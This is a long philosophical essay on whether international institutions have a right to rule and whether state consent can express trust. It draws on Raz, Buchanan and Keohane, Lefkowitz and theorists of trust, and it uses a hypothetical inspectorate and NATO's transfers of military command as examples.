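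In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) propose a public standard for bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the Security Council. Like Adams, they want a minimum that people with different moral views can accept, so that states can support the same trade body even if each would have preferred a different one. An institution that meets this minimum has a right to rule in a somewhat weaker sense than Raz's. Its officials may make rules and try to secure compliance, and others have moral reasons to comply, or at least not to interfere, that don't depend on a rule's content.

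Buchanan and Keohane give consent a limited place in their standard. They reject the consent of states in general as a basis for legitimacy, because a tyranny that violates its people's rights has no legitimacy to pass on. Some defenders of universal consent say that it protects weak states from strong ones, as the autonomy-based account suggests. Buchanan and Keohane reply that weak states are a majority in multilateral institutions and have more to fear from what powerful states do outside them. Requiring every state's consent would also give tyrannies a veto.

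Buchanan and Keohane would presume an institution illegitimate if it lacked the ongoing consent of democratic states that respect their citizens' rights, and they suggest that states might reaffirm the founding treaty periodically. Not every such state has to consent. Switzerland stayed out of the United Nations until 2002, and if a democracy waging an unjust war withheld its consent, that could hardly discredit an institution set up to restrain such wars. Democratic consent is also not enough to make an institution legitimate, because a weak democracy cannot easily stay out of the World Trade Organization, voters have little control over officials at the end of a long chain of delegation, and democratic governments tend to neglect foreigners.

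The standard also has three substantive criteria. The first, minimal moral acceptability, requires that an institution not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, which include subsistence, physical security and freedom from slavery. Buchanan and Keohane keep this demand low because people disagree about what global justice requires beyond it. They also warn against "duty dumping", which is assuming that an institution has a duty to solve a problem merely because it has the resources and nobody else is acting.

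Comparative benefit means the institution provides goods that states could not otherwise obtain. Its legitimacy comes into question if a feasible and morally acceptable alternative would do significantly better and the transition would not be too burdensome. The inspectorate could outperform every national agency and still fail this test if states could easily replace it with a body that got 98 right.

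Institutional integrity requires that an institution's conduct reasonably match its own procedures and goals. The UN's Oil-for-Food Programme allowed Iraq, then under sanctions, to sell $64.2 billion of oil to pay for food and other humanitarian goods. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein and his associates, and UN overseers did not follow the organisation's accountability procedures. Such failures give outsiders reason to think that the people in charge are untrustworthy or incompetent, and therefore to doubt that the institution will provide benefits in the future.

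Buchanan and Keohane do not treat these criteria as strictly necessary. An institution's claim to legitimacy is stronger the more of them it meets and the more fully it meets them. They might accept a body without integrity if it protected basic rights in important ways and the alternatives were worse. Modest gains in trade, however, would not excuse human rights abuses.

Insiders know more than outsiders about whether an institution meets these criteria, so the standard also covers how it handles information. An institution must produce reliable information for coordination and give usable information to those who hold it to account. Outsiders must also be able to challenge who holds it to account and for what. The World Bank has long been highly accountable, but mainly to its largest donors, which does little for the people its projects affect. Journalists, researchers and campaign groups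 should be able to check an institution's claims and combine the scattered evidence.

An institution that refuses to disclose information gives people reason to suspect it, just as a car dealer who turns away an independent mechanic gives the buyer reason to suspect the car. Buchanan and Keohane concede that openness can do harm, for instance by encouraging negotiators to posture, so they hold a strong presumption in favor of transparency that good reasons can override. The inspectorate might let outside engineers recheck a sample of its findings but withhold site plans that a saboteur could use.

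Lefkowitz treats meeting the standard as evidence that an institution satisfies Raz's condition, because such an institution is probably making a good-faith effort to determine what justice requires. Christiano accepts that these institutions may produce tolerable outcomes that states often have reason to go along with, but denies that states must do so when they disagree. Lefkowitz replies that the dissenting state's judgment is fallible and biased too. This is a good reply when bias causes most of the errors. But an honest and open inspectorate may still lack expertise in chemistry, so on technical questions states would need to see its record as well as its procedures.

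### Whether better results give a right to rule

Many people give good advice without having a right to anyone's obedience. Scherz's *You Can't Tell Me What to Do!* discusses Leslie Green's example of Carol, an excellent investment counsellor whose advice would serve David better than his own judgment. Carol has no authority over David's money unless he gives it to her. John Simmons makes a similar point about an insurance company. The company may be efficient, charitable and cheap, but a person who has not bought a policy owes it nothing. By the same reasoning, a state that never engaged the inspectorate could ignore its orders even while admiring its work.

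One reply appeals to the independence condition, since David's savings are the sort of thing he may prefer to manage himself, even badly. Scherz thinks the condition has too little content to show which matters are of that sort, and draws the line by who is affected. If David loses his savings, the loss is mainly his own, but a state that misclassifies a dangerous plant puts other people at risk. She holds that a subject's own interests cannot ground authority over it without further authorisation, but that its duties to others can, at least provisionally.

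Lefkowitz adds that a state owes obedience to the people it is more likely to treat justly if it obeys, not to the institution. If the government ignores the inspectorate, for example, the villagers beside the plant are the ones who can complain. This weakens the comparison with Simmons's insurance company, because the company demands money for itself.

The inspectorate's standing remains a problem. Suppose a powerful state's environment ministry begins inspecting its neighbours' plants uninvited and also gets 90 right. *(Relative) Authority and Inter-legality* reports Nicole Roughan's objection that Raz leaves out who should hold authority and by what process. *The Limits of Razian Authority* reports a related complaint from Scott Hershovitz, that the normal justification condition cannot deny legitimacy to a rational and expert dictator.

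Coordination may help to choose among equally good candidates for authority. Scherz discusses David Enoch's example of a passenger who shouts "All to the left!" in an emergency. The others should move left because that is the instruction they have all heard, and if people keep following her, she may gradually acquire authority. But Scherz thinks being the obvious focus for coordination is not enough, and that those subject to an authority must have a way of authorising it as equals. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz considers whether consent or community membership might supply the special connection between rulers and ruled that his critics find missing.

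The objection succeeds against the claim that good results alone give an institution a general right to rule. It is less persuasive against a duty to accept reliable findings on a narrow question where mistakes would injure other people. If the uninvited ministry's inspectors have shown that a neighbour's plant is dangerous, the neighbour should stop running it, but need not let the ministry impose fines. The ministry would need something like the accountability and democratic consent that Buchanan and Keohane require to have that wider power.

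### Disagreement about what counts as better

So far, a score of 90 has been better than one of 75 because every mistake counted equally. Suppose instead that the inspectorate's ten mistakes were all dangerous plants it passed as safe, while the agency missed only one dangerous plant but wrongly condemned 24 safe ones. The inspectorate does better only if missing a dangerous plant is less than about 2.7 times as bad as condemning a safe one (24 extra false alarms divided by nine extra missed dangers). A government that fears a disaster will prefer its own agency, while one that worries more about jobs may prefer the inspectorate, and both may have read the evidence correctly.

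States may also disagree about whose interests count. A government might say that it should consider only its own citizens, so fewer accidents abroad are no improvement. Scherz answers that a state exists to serve its citizens, who have duties to respect people elsewhere. Even if the state is seen as a people with its own interests, that people has duties to other peoples. She also reports a deeper worry from the philosopher Fabienne Peter, who argues that on many political questions nobody has a sufficiently justified belief about what should be done. Most policy questions lack the clear answers that genocide and slavery have. If nobody can tell which result is better, the normal justification condition gives no guidance.

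Some disagreements do not change how institutions rank. An inspectorate that missed one dangerous plant and condemned nine safe ones would do better than the agency however a government weighed the two kinds of error. Disagreement may even strengthen the case for an authority where states need a common answer. For example, two countries on the same river cannot run a joint warning system with different lists of dangerous plants. But the need for a common list does not show that any particular list is fair, and the state that bears most of the cost can reasonably ask for a say in how the inspectorate draws it up.

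Buchanan and Keohane expect moral disagreement to persist, even about how unfair an institution must be to lose its legitimacy. They therefore ask for agreement only on a minimum and want institutions to keep their goals open to challenge. Their approach is more useful for exposing a bad institution than for choosing between two decent ones with different priorities. For example, more accurate inspections would not settle how many safe plants states should be willing to close to avoid missing a dangerous one. States would have to negotiate that trade-off before they could judge the inspectorate by a common measure.

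## Consent as an expression of trust

Until states have negotiated that trade-off, the inspectors have to make it. A state that accepts their findings in advance is leaving part of a political choice to people it does not control. It may do so under pressure or for lack of a better offer. But it may also believe that the inspectors will choose competently and in good faith, in which case its consent partly expresses trust. Lefkowitz suggests that in a few such cases consent may be valuable in itself, apart from any good rules it helps to produce.

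### Trust and reliance

Kant's neighbours are said to have set their clocks by his daily walk. Annette Baier (1986), in *Trust and Antitrust*, used this story to distinguish trust from reliance, which is counting on someone to act in a certain way for whatever reason. If Kant had slept in one day, his neighbours might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. Betrayal becomes possible when someone leaves something she cares about in another person's care. Parents who hire a babysitter cannot tell her how to respond to every cry, so they leave her some discretion, which she could abuse. For Baier, the parents trust the babysitter if they rely on her goodwill, but merely rely on her if they count on a hidden camera to keep her honest.

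Russell Hardin (2002), in *Trust and Trustworthiness*, argues that trust requires less than goodwill. On his account, one person trusts another when she thinks he has an interest in taking her interests seriously, typically because he wants their relationship to continue. A shopkeeper can trust a supplier who does not particularly like her, provided he wants next year's order. Katherine Hawley (2014), in *Trust, Distrust and Commitment*, argues instead that to trust someone to do something is to believe that he has a commitment to do it and to rely on him to meet it. Kant had made no commitment to be punctual, so his neighbours could neither trust nor distrust him to be.

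If a government expects honest reports from the inspectorate only because the inspectors want their contracts renewed, Hardin could count this as trust, but Baier could not. Hawley's account fits institutions most easily, since a charter commits an inspectorate to certain tasks whether or not its staff feel goodwill. The rough definition of trust as accepting exposure to another's discretion, in the belief that the other will use it competently and in good faith, also suits institutions. It keeps Baier's discretion and exposure but replaces her goodwill with good faith, which a judge can show to both parties without feeling affection for either.

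### Whether a state can trust

This definition includes a belief, and it is not obvious that states have beliefs. Pavel treats states as corporate agents but observes that few present a unified position or keep a consistent foreign policy across branches of government and from one administration to the next. A single ratification may reflect a negotiator's enthusiasm, a president's indifference and a legislature's wish to please an ally.

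Perhaps only people can trust, and a state's trust is shorthand for the trust of particular people. In *Trusting Enemies*, Nicholas Wheeler (2018) argues that leaders of hostile states can build trust by meeting face to face. One of his cases shows how limited the effect of that trust may be. In February 1999 India's prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, travelled to Lahore to meet his Pakistani counterpart, Nawaz Sharif. By May the two countries were fighting around Kargil, because Pakistani soldiers had crossed the line that divides Kashmir. Whatever Vajpayee thought of Sharif, India was also vulnerable to the actions of Pakistan's generals.

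Citizens' trust is also a poor substitute for the state's trust. Most people in a country may tell pollsters that they trust the United Nations while their government refuses to give it any new power. Or their government may give it a power that few of them have heard of.

It is more useful to think of a state's trust as a policy. A state trusts an institution when its standing arrangements leave some matter to the institution's discretion, and the officials responsible keep those arrangements largely because they judge the institution competent and honest. Laws, budgets and military plans can carry the policy from one government to the next. Without the officials' judgment as a condition, a state would count as trusting any institution it had simply forgotten to leave. If only half the officials share that judgment, the state trusts the institution only to a degree.

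A government that accepts a court's jurisdiction in advance cannot know who will be on the bench when someone sues it, so it has to trust the way the court selects and restrains its judges more than any particular judge. Distrust is often more personal, since governments that call a court biased usually mean that its present judges have bad motives.

### What obedience can express

The idea that following the law can express trust appears in *The Obligation to Obey* (Raz 1985), which mainly argues that people have no general obligation to obey the law, even in a reasonably just state. Raz writes that he would feel insulted by the suggestion that he refrains from murder because the law forbids it. A decent person has better reasons, and those reasons also make the law just. Similarly, a government doesn't express trust in the Genocide Convention by refraining from genocide, since it should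 refrain anyway. Following a directive can express trust only if the directive makes a difference to what the follower does or has reason to do.

Raz then describes an obligation that depends on neither the law's usefulness nor a promise. Nobody has to form a friendship, but friends owe each other loyalty, which is part of what makes them friends. Some people have a similar sense of belonging to their political community. If the law expresses the community's will justly and accurately, this sense of belonging naturally includes what Raz calls respect for law, the belief that they should obey the law because it is theirs. Obeying then expresses their "confidence and trust in its justice". Someone with this attitude would feel disloyal if she broke the law for convenience, even if she harmed nobody.

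Raz thinks this attitude is valuable in itself when the community deserves it. But he denies that anyone has a duty to adopt it or that it comes from consent. He thinks it grows over time, as friendships do. Raz remembered formally undertaking to obey only once, in an oath during national service, when refusing would have meant a court martial. He did not think the oath ever bound him.

Raz gives consent a larger role in *The Authority of States*, where he argues that it can extend a government's authority only so far as it has value in itself. People who consent to a reasonably just government as a way of identifying with their community come under its authority. Such consent matters because, under the service conception, a government's authority varies by person and subject. The greatest living expert on pharmaceuticals, for example, does not need to defer to the government about drug safety,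 but she may come under its authority even on that subject if she consents to it as an expression of belonging.

Belonging can add to authority in this way, but it cannot be the general bond between rulers and ruled that Raz's critics found missing, because a government also has authority over tourists, who don't identify with it, and over residents who detest it.

### Lefkowitz's argument by premises

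Lefkowitz moves from citizens to states. With Raz's help, one can reconstruct an argument for his claim that consent is sometimes "an intrinsically valuable expression of trust":

1. Trust in a political community or institution that deserves it is valuable in itself, and so is a sincere expression of that trust.
2. Some international communities or institutions deserve trust.
3. States are capable of trust.
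4. An act of consent expresses trust if the state consents at least partly because it trusts, and if the act exposes it to the other's discretion.
5. Some acts of state consent fit that description.
6. So some acts of state consent are valuable in themselves, whatever rules or decisions they lead to.

The conclusion is Lefkowitz's. The first premise adapts what Raz says about citizens, and the others fill the gap between the two.

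Trust in a "community" also includes trust in its other members, not only in its institutions. A state that agrees to majority voting can be outvoted by the other members, and it also depends on the officials who carry out the result. Follesdal, in *The Significance of State Consent*, thinks that states are more likely to accept majority voting when they trust the others not to exploit differences in power and when every state expects to be on the winning side often. A state could expect to win often without trusting the others at all, so its consent alone does not show which of the two persuaded it.

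Pavel's account of sovereignty suggests an objection to the first premise. She holds that a state's autonomy, unlike a person's, is not necessarily good in itself, because its value comes from what it does for citizens. The same might be true of a state's trust. If so, trust between governments would be valuable because it is useful, and calling it intrinsically valuable would treat states too much like friends.

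The value of consent as an expression of trust arguably belongs to a relationship between peoples, which their governments can express on their behalf. In 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed to put French and German coal and steel production under a common High Authority. His declaration promised to make war between the two countries "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". The plan was partly a substitute for trust, since each country would be less able to arm secretly against the other, whatever its intentions. But it also required trust, because both governments, and the four that joined them, had to leave decisions about their heavy industry to a new body. A French citizen who had lived through the German occupation could have valued that as a reconciliation as well as for its effect on steel prices. She might also have noticed that France wanted access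 to German coal and that West Germany wanted to be treated as an equal.

Lefkowitz is prudent to restrict himself to a few cases. Raz admits that many people feel no such attachment even to their own country. He suggests that societies have become less homogeneous and less sure of their identity. The world as a whole is even more divided.

The conclusion also does not mention a duty to obey. Lefkowitz ties that duty to doing better at realizing justice, so on his view trust cannot create it where obedience would make things worse. The claim that trust adds to an institution's right to rule therefore needs Raz's idea that expressive consent extends authority, and the two philosophers' views conflict in some cases.

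The state whose own agency classifies 95 facilities correctly, compared with the inspectorate's 90, has no duty to defer if only accuracy matters. If Raz's argument applies to states, consent that expresses a valuable sense of membership could still bring the state under the inspectorate's authority. But deferring would mean misclassifying five more facilities, some of which might be dangerous plants near villages across the border. The villagers could reasonably object to being endangered by the state's loyalty, and trust cannot justify sacrificing them. Raz's extension is easier to accept when the state itself would bear the harm, or when the inspectorate is only slightly less accurate than the state's agency, so trust may still extend an institution's authority slightly.

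### Evidence, part or cause

Consent might be connected with trust in several ways. It might be evidence that a state already trusts an institution, or it might lead to trust later, if the state joins for other reasons and comes to believe in the institution through experience. Consent might also be part of trusting, because trust involves exposure to risk as well as belief. Parents who praise a babysitter but never leave the house have not yet entrusted her with anything. Only this last connection could give consent value in itself.

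Consent has intrinsic value as an expression of trust only if it is part of that trust. If consent is only evidence that a state believes an institution is trustworthy, it has no intrinsic value, since a cabinet minute could provide the same evidence. If consent merely causes later trust, it is valuable as a means. It may not have even that effect, because a state that joins a badly run institution will learn to distrust it.

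The causal connection may still matter for legitimacy. According to the comment on EJIL: Talk!, Lefkowitz suggests that more belief in international law's legitimacy may generate more actual legitimacy, much as wider recognition could make the inspectorate more accurate. Consent could start that process before anyone trusts the institution. The comment also warns that the process can run in reverse. The less plausible the law's claim to coordinate a system of justice becomes, the less effective the law can be and the further it falls short of that claim.

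The terms of an agreement limit how much a government's signature can show about its trust. Suppose a government gains 3 units by joining the inspectorate if the inspectors act well, and loses the amount in the table if they act badly. Some governments also face a penalty for staying out. With these invented figures, a government that cares only about the expected result should join if its confidence that the inspectors will act well is at least the figure in the last column.

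| Terms of the choice | Loss if the inspectors act badly | Penalty for staying out | Lowest confidence at which joining pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards and no pressure | 9 | 0 | 75% |
| A right to leave quickly | 1 | 0 | 25% |
| Threat of moderate sanctions | 9 | 6 | 25% |
| Threat of heavy sanctions | 9 | 9 | 0% |

The threshold is the loss minus the penalty, divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. On the first row it is 9 divided by 12, or 0.75, so a government that joins on those terms must be fairly confident in the inspectors. On the second or third row, a government that joins may think the inspectors more likely to act badly than well, and on the last row it might join even if it were certain that they were corrupt. A government's signature alone therefore does not show how much it trusts the inspectors.

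Andrew Kydd (2005), in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, applies similar reasoning to rival states. For Kydd, trust is a belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. A state can encourage that belief with a costly signal, a gesture that a hostile state would be unwilling to make. In December 1988, for instance, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would unilaterally cut its armed forces by half a million troops. Such signals, however, are mainly evidence that the sender deserves trust, which leaves open whether the sender trusts anyone else.

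### When consent is strategic

Governments usually join institutions to get something, so a sceptic may say that calculation alone, without trust, explains their consent. The law does not exclude this. In *Consenting Is Not Willing*, Pellet (2023) distinguishes consent from will. According to Besson's summary of the chapter, he holds that a state's consent can be valid even though no state's will is entirely free. The willingness behind consent is greatest in a state's unilateral acts, weaker when it accepts a treaty, and almost absent in customary law. Besson also reports Catherine Brölmann's argument that an international organisation's consent has become detached from the state of mind that lawyers presume to lie behind consent.

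Ratification also does not conventionally express trust. The words "we apologise" express regret even when a government says them insincerely, but the words of a ratification express no opinion of the institution.

A state can consent out of self-interest and still trust the institution. A patient may want an operation because she wants to get well, but let a particular surgeon decide what to do once she is unconscious because she trusts him. A small exporting country might likewise join a trade tribunal purely for the money, but it will expect to make money only if it believes that the tribunal will treat it fairly against larger opponents. On Hardin's account, trust itself rests on a judgment about interests.

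The sceptic is right that a government's consent does not express trust if pressure or habit would have led it to sign regardless of what it thought of the institution. This is true even if its officials think well of the judges. The fourth premise of the argument excludes such cases, which may be common.

### Safeguards and partial trust

Treaties contain many provisions that seem to make trust unnecessary, such as inspections, appeals, vetoes, time limits and exit clauses. According to Besson's summary of a chapter by Christian Tams, states insist on consenting before they submit to an international court, and usually do so formally and explicitly, because the process is intrusive and the outcome uncertain. Once they have consented, the court decides how far the consent reaches and how the law applies to the dispute. A state may negotiate its consent warily because it knows how much discretion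 it is about to give the court.

In *Trusting Relationships in International Politics*, Vincent Keating and Jan Ruzicka (2014) argue that trust between states should be identified by looking at hedging, meaning the precautions a state takes in case the other side lets it down. They reject several other indicators because states that distrust each other can still cooperate, leaders can speak of trust without feeling it, and a state can take a calculated risk without trusting the other side. Declining to hedge, or giving up existing hedges, is better evidence of trust. Keating and Ruzicka compare US-Soviet relations, which would wrongly count as trusting under the other indicators, with the US-Japan alliance, where they find trust developing.

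Most treaties contain hedges, but a hedge doesn't always show a lack of trust, because trust is usually limited to certain matters. A woman may trust her accountant with her tax return but not with her children, and keeping copies of her receipts doesn't mean she distrusts him. Similarly, a state can trust inspectors to identify dangerous plants while denying them any say over what the plants produce. Within that limit, the state still trusts them with discretion they could misuse.

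The number of safeguards in a treaty is a poor measure of distrust, because governments can want the same safeguard for different reasons. Two governments might both demand a right of appeal against inspectors' findings, one because it thinks honest inspectors sometimes misread a pressure gauge, and the other because it suspects them of taking bribes. Only the second doubts the inspectors' good faith. A third government might trust the present inspectors completely but want the right of appeal in case a later director is worse.

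A state that consents to inspections with safeguards can still show partial trust. But if it may veto any finding it dislikes, it has given the inspectors no power to find against it, and its consent hardly expresses trust. The degree of trust depends on how much harm the inspectors could do before the safeguards stopped them.

### Consent as assurance

Follesdal reads consent differently, as a way for a state to tell others what to expect from it. If trust is involved, the other states are then trusting the consenting state. A government that ratifies a ban on dumping chemicals in a shared river tells its neighbours they can plan for clean water. They may build a reservoir instead of a treatment plant, and they will be worse off if the government changes its mind.

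Such assurances also benefit the state that gives them. By binding itself, a state can obtain cooperation that others would otherwise refuse. The requirement that it consent gives it some protection from domination and expresses its equal status. Others can better predict what the state will do. But consent works as a signal only if they share an understanding that it excludes or overrides some of the state's other reasons for action, and know that the state generally respects international law.

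Follesdal explains why the assurance binds by appealing to a principle of non-manipulation, which he develops from work by T. M. Scanlon, Neil MacCormick and H. L. A. Hart. Under this principle, people should not deliberately create expectations in others about their own conduct and then frustrate them. For example, a state that persuades its neighbours to build a reservoir and then dumps chemicals in the river has used them for its own purposes. The principle does not rest on anyone's consent, so it avoids the regress faced by the rule that agreements must be kept.

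Follesdal considers a duty of fair play instead, which would forbid states to benefit from others' compliance without doing their part. He rejects it as a full explanation because a state is bound before it benefits. Fair play also fails to explain why force and fraud excuse a state from a treaty. The assurance reading explains this more easily. States want to be able to bind themselves because it gives them some control over the future, and signing under duress doesn't give them the kind of control they want.

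This reading also applies to governments that do not represent their people. Besson lets only democratic states exempt themselves by refusing consent. Follesdal finds value in the consent of authoritarian states too, because their neighbours need to predict their behaviour on piracy or the climate, and their populations have reason to avoid foreign domination.

Assurance probably accounts for more treaties than trust does. It explains, for example, why states ratify precise rules that leave nobody any discretion, and why they sometimes consent to norms that already bind them, since public confirmation is still informative. Lefkowitz's claim therefore cannot be true of consent in general.

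A state that lets an independent court judge its future conduct can be both expressing trust in the court and reassuring its neighbours, who know that it will not be the judge in its own case. The reassurance requires the state to expose itself to the court's rulings. If it expects a fair hearing, it is relying on its trust in the court to reassure them. If it expects leniency or plans to ignore the court, it offers the same assurance without that trust. One test is whether the state gave the court more discretion than the assurance required, since a government that wanted only to reassure its neighbours could often do so with a narrow promise and a fixed penalty.

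### Trust that an institution does not deserve

For Raz, the value of respect for law depends on whether the community deserves that respect. If a state sincerely trusts a corrupt inspectorate, its consent may express that trust, but it adds nothing to the inspectorate's right to rule. It may also do harm by giving the inspectors more power to abuse and by encouraging other states to join.

This condition creates a difficulty for the view that trust adds to legitimacy. Trust contributes nothing if an institution does not deserve it, and if the institution does deserve it, its competence and fairness may already give it whatever authority it has. Lefkowitz himself holds that international institutions can have some legitimacy on instrumental grounds even if they are neither democratic nor the product of a fair agreement. On that view, an institution could be legitimate even if no member had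 ever trusted it.

One answer is that being trustworthy and being trusted are different goods. A neighbour may be reliable for years without anyone on the street giving him a spare key. When someone does, he becomes no more reliable, but the two now have a relationship they lacked before. This is enough to support Lefkowitz's claim about intrinsic value, but it does not show that the neighbour has acquired a right to give orders. Establishing such a right for an institution requires either Raz's extension of authority, with its limits, or an instrumental argument that wider recognition helps the institution work better.

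Careless trust is a harder case. Suppose a government joins the inspectorate without ever investigating it, because the president likes the director, and the inspectors turn out to be excellent. The institution deserves the trust, but the government has no good reason to think so. Its consent might still have some value as a friendly gesture, much as a child's trust does. But officials' decisions affect other people's safety, so their trust should rest on evidence. That requirement further reduces the number of cases that fit Lefkowitz's claim.

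### Four signs of trust

No document records a state's trust directly, and ministers have reasons to exaggerate it. The definition of trust and the objections to Lefkowitz's argument suggest four things to look for in an act of consent. They are a proposal and not an established scale:

1. Discretion given: how much the institution may decide that the treaty leaves open.
2. Exposure to harm: how much the state and its people stand to lose if the institution decides badly.
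3. Safeguards kept: how far the state can still prevent, limit or reverse those losses, for example through a veto, an appeal or a right to leave.
4. Endurance after an unwelcome decision: whether the state leaves the institution's powers in place after the institution has used them against its wishes.

Transfers of military command and advance acceptance of a court's jurisdiction are good cases for these tests because both can involve wide discretion and serious losses.

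Discretion comes first because a state can trust an institution only with decisions the institution is free to make. A treaty that lists every dangerous chemical and the permitted quantity of each leaves inspectors little to decide. Reservations can be useful evidence of how much a state trusts an institution. Pavel thinks that a reservation against a court's power to interpret and enforce a treaty can affect the treaty's authority more than a reservation against a rule of conduct. It is also more likely to show what the state thinks of the institution. However, wide discretion is not always a sign of trust, because negotiators who cannot agree on a definition sometimes leave it vague and let the institution deal with the consequences.

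Exposure shows whether the discretion could do harm. A country without a chemical industry can give the inspectorate sweeping powers at no risk. It also matters who would be harmed. A junta that lets foreign inspectors close the factories of a minority it persecutes has exposed the minority, not itself, and it would be perverse to credit the junta with trust.

A state's risk depends on its safeguards as well as on how much it could lose. A state that could lose 9 units but can leave after losing 1 has accepted a small risk. A lack of safeguards is weaker evidence of trust when the state could not have demanded them. A poor country that signs a treaty without an exit clause may have failed to get one. Keating and Ruzicka's test is more informative when a state turned down a precaution it could have had or gave up one it already had.

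If a state stays in an institution after losing, that suggests its consent did not depend on always winning. A government that joined because it expected favourable decisions has a reason to leave after a bad one, whereas a government that trusts the institution can accept that an honest body will sometimes decide against it. Complying with a ruling is different from continuing to accept the institution's authority. Japan promised to abide by the whaling judgment and then removed whaling from the Court's jurisdiction, so it accepted the decision but not the Court's continuing power over the subject. Another state might defy one ruling but still accept the institution's powers. Staying is also weak evidence of trust if leaving would be ruinous. The clearest evidence is a state that could leave with little harm to itself, has lost something it cared about, and stays even after a new party takes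 office.

None of these signs reveals the belief that trust requires, and each has other explanations. But each explanation leads us to expect different behaviour from the state. If it consented under pressure, it should try to withdraw or add safeguards once the pressure lifts. If it wanted only to reassure its neighbours, it should prefer narrow promises and lose interest when the neighbours stop paying attention. If it trusts the institution, it should be willing to grant further discretion when a new problem arises, even without a reward. Cabinet papers, parliamentary debates and military plans can help show why officials made these choices, especially documents they did not expect outsiders to read.

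The signs may also reflect trust that developed after the state joined. A government might accept the inspectorate under threat of heavy sanctions, lose several disputes over its plants, and remain a member for twenty years after the threat ends. By then it may well trust the inspectors, and its decision to stay might express that trust even though its original signature did not.

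## NATO command: what allies hand over and what they keep

Military command is a hard test for the four signs of trust, because a commander's mistake can kill soldiers before anyone has time to appeal. Members of the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), an alliance of 32 European and North American states, have put troops under one another's generals since 1951. They have also written down in unusual detail what a government hands over.

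### From the Council to the commands

Every member has a seat on the North Atlantic Council, which makes NATO's political decisions by consensus. As Petra Ochmannova, a NATO lawyer, explains in the NATO Legal Gazette's *NATO Legal Cornerstones* (2014), a proposal passes unless a member objects before a deadline, so governments consent by staying silent. Any member can stop an operation before it starts by objecting.

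When the Council wants an operation, the Supreme Allied Commander Europe, who has always been an American, plans it from a headquarters near Mons in Belgium. Member governments comment on drafts, and the operation can begin only when the Council has approved the final plan, again by consensus.

The supreme commander has two kinds of headquarters below him. Three joint force commands, at Brunssum in the Netherlands, Naples in Italy and Norfolk in Virginia, run combined land, sea and air operations in their regions. Three component commands each specialise in one kind of force across the whole alliance. These headquarters are permanent and have many staff officers, but the supreme commander has few soldiers in ordinary times. Most troops stay under national command until their government transfers them, according to *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from the Estonian defence institute ICDS.

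### Degrees of command

A government that transfers a unit to NATO does not hand over everything that "command" means at home. NATO's *AJP-01*, the alliance's basic doctrine, distinguishes several degrees of authority:

| Degree | What its holder may do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Full command | Give orders on every aspect of operations and administration | Exists only within a country's own forces, so no NATO commander has it |
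| Operational command | Give missions to subordinate commanders, deploy units and reassign forces | Does not cover administration |
| Operational control | Deploy and direct units for specific missions, usually with limits of function, time or place | Does not allow the holder to use parts of a unit separately, or to run its administration or supply |
| Tactical command | Give forces the tasks needed for a mission that a higher authority has set | Does not extend to choosing the mission |
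| Tactical control | Direct movements in detail, usually on the spot | Covers only what the assigned task requires |

Governments normally transfer operational command or operational control. Under NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025), a commander with operational command can use a unit anywhere in his assigned area. A commander with only operational control can use it only within the strategic plan that the Council has approved, and he normally may not split it up.

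A NATO commander's authority over allied forces resembles that of a hospital that borrows a surgical team from another hospital. The borrowing hospital can tell the team which patients to operate on this month, but it can't send the anaesthetist to a third hospital, change anyone's salary or dismiss the surgeon.

### One battalion's transfer of authority

A NATO member with troops to spare can still keep them out of a peacekeeping mission after a ceasefire. Its government can refuse in the Council, which stops the mission for everyone, or approve the mission and send nobody. Ochmannova notes that members have no legal duty to contribute to such a mission. Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty does require them to help an ally under armed attack, but that help can be political or financial.

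The government offers the battalion for six months, under operational control, to escort aid convoys and guard depots in the eastern province. It rules out crowd control, because its soldiers are not trained for it and its voters remember a demonstration that ended badly. A limit like this, which a state places on how a multinational commander may use its forces, is called a national caveat. At this stage the government could still shrink the offer, add restrictions or withdraw it.

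The government then trains the battalion and prepares it to move. It transfers authority over the battalion where the troops embark or assemble, after the Council has ordered the plan's execution and the supreme commander's headquarters has activated the force. Until then the battalion takes orders only from its own country. The government can still keep it at home, though by now the planners are counting on its 600 soldiers and would have to replace them.

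After the transfer, the supreme commander delegates his authority to a joint force commander, who delegates it to a general in the country. None of them can pass on more authority than they received. The general may send the battalion along a dangerous road without consulting its national government, but she may not send it to the western province, lend its engineers to another unit or use it for crowd control.

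Even an order within those terms may not be carried out. In the NATO Legal Gazette, Thomas Randall, who spent nine years as the supreme commander's legal adviser, describes officers known as red-card holders, who represent their governments in NATO operations centres. They can stop their own country's forces from carrying out an order that they think breaks national law or policy. If the general wants the battalion to escort a convoy past a market where a protest is gathering, its red-card holder can refuse. Randall writes that national direction "always 'trumps' NATO orders", including orders based on a plan that the same government approved in the Council.

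If the battalion's colonel disobeys without his government's support, only his own country can punish him. The government also has the final say over when to rotate the troops, although it is supposed to coordinate with the NATO commander. It keeps full command, so it can bring the battalion home early, though this would annoy its allies and might make them less safe.

The general's authority over the soldiers therefore comes from their own state, which has told them to obey her and can court-martial them if they don't. In Raz's terms, her orders normally give the colonel an exclusionary reason, since he is not supposed to weigh each one against his own view of the campaign. They do not exclude the government's judgment in the same way, because the government can reconsider any order, though it lets most through unexamined.

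### National caveats in Afghanistan

In 2006, rioters attacked the Norwegian team stationed in Meymana, in north-western Afghanistan. The Norwegians were outgunned and called for help. According to *NATO at War* (2014), the NATO-led International Security Assistance Force (ISAF) could not send nearby allied troops because of national caveats, which are limits that governments place on how commanders may use their troops.

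Caveats could restrict where soldiers went, which missions they supported or when they could use lethal force. Randall recalls that two NATO members would not let their aircraft support friendly troops under fire if the controller guiding the aircraft came from a country that had not ratified Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States, which had the most troops in Afghanistan, has not ratified the protocol.

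Some governments also resisted agreed policy without a formal caveat. The Council had approved rules for handing prisoners to the Afghan authorities, but one member handed over nobody for weeks. Randall and a four-star general asked its representative, a colonel, for the reason. He replied that he could not answer even the supreme commander's questions and that they would have to ask his government.

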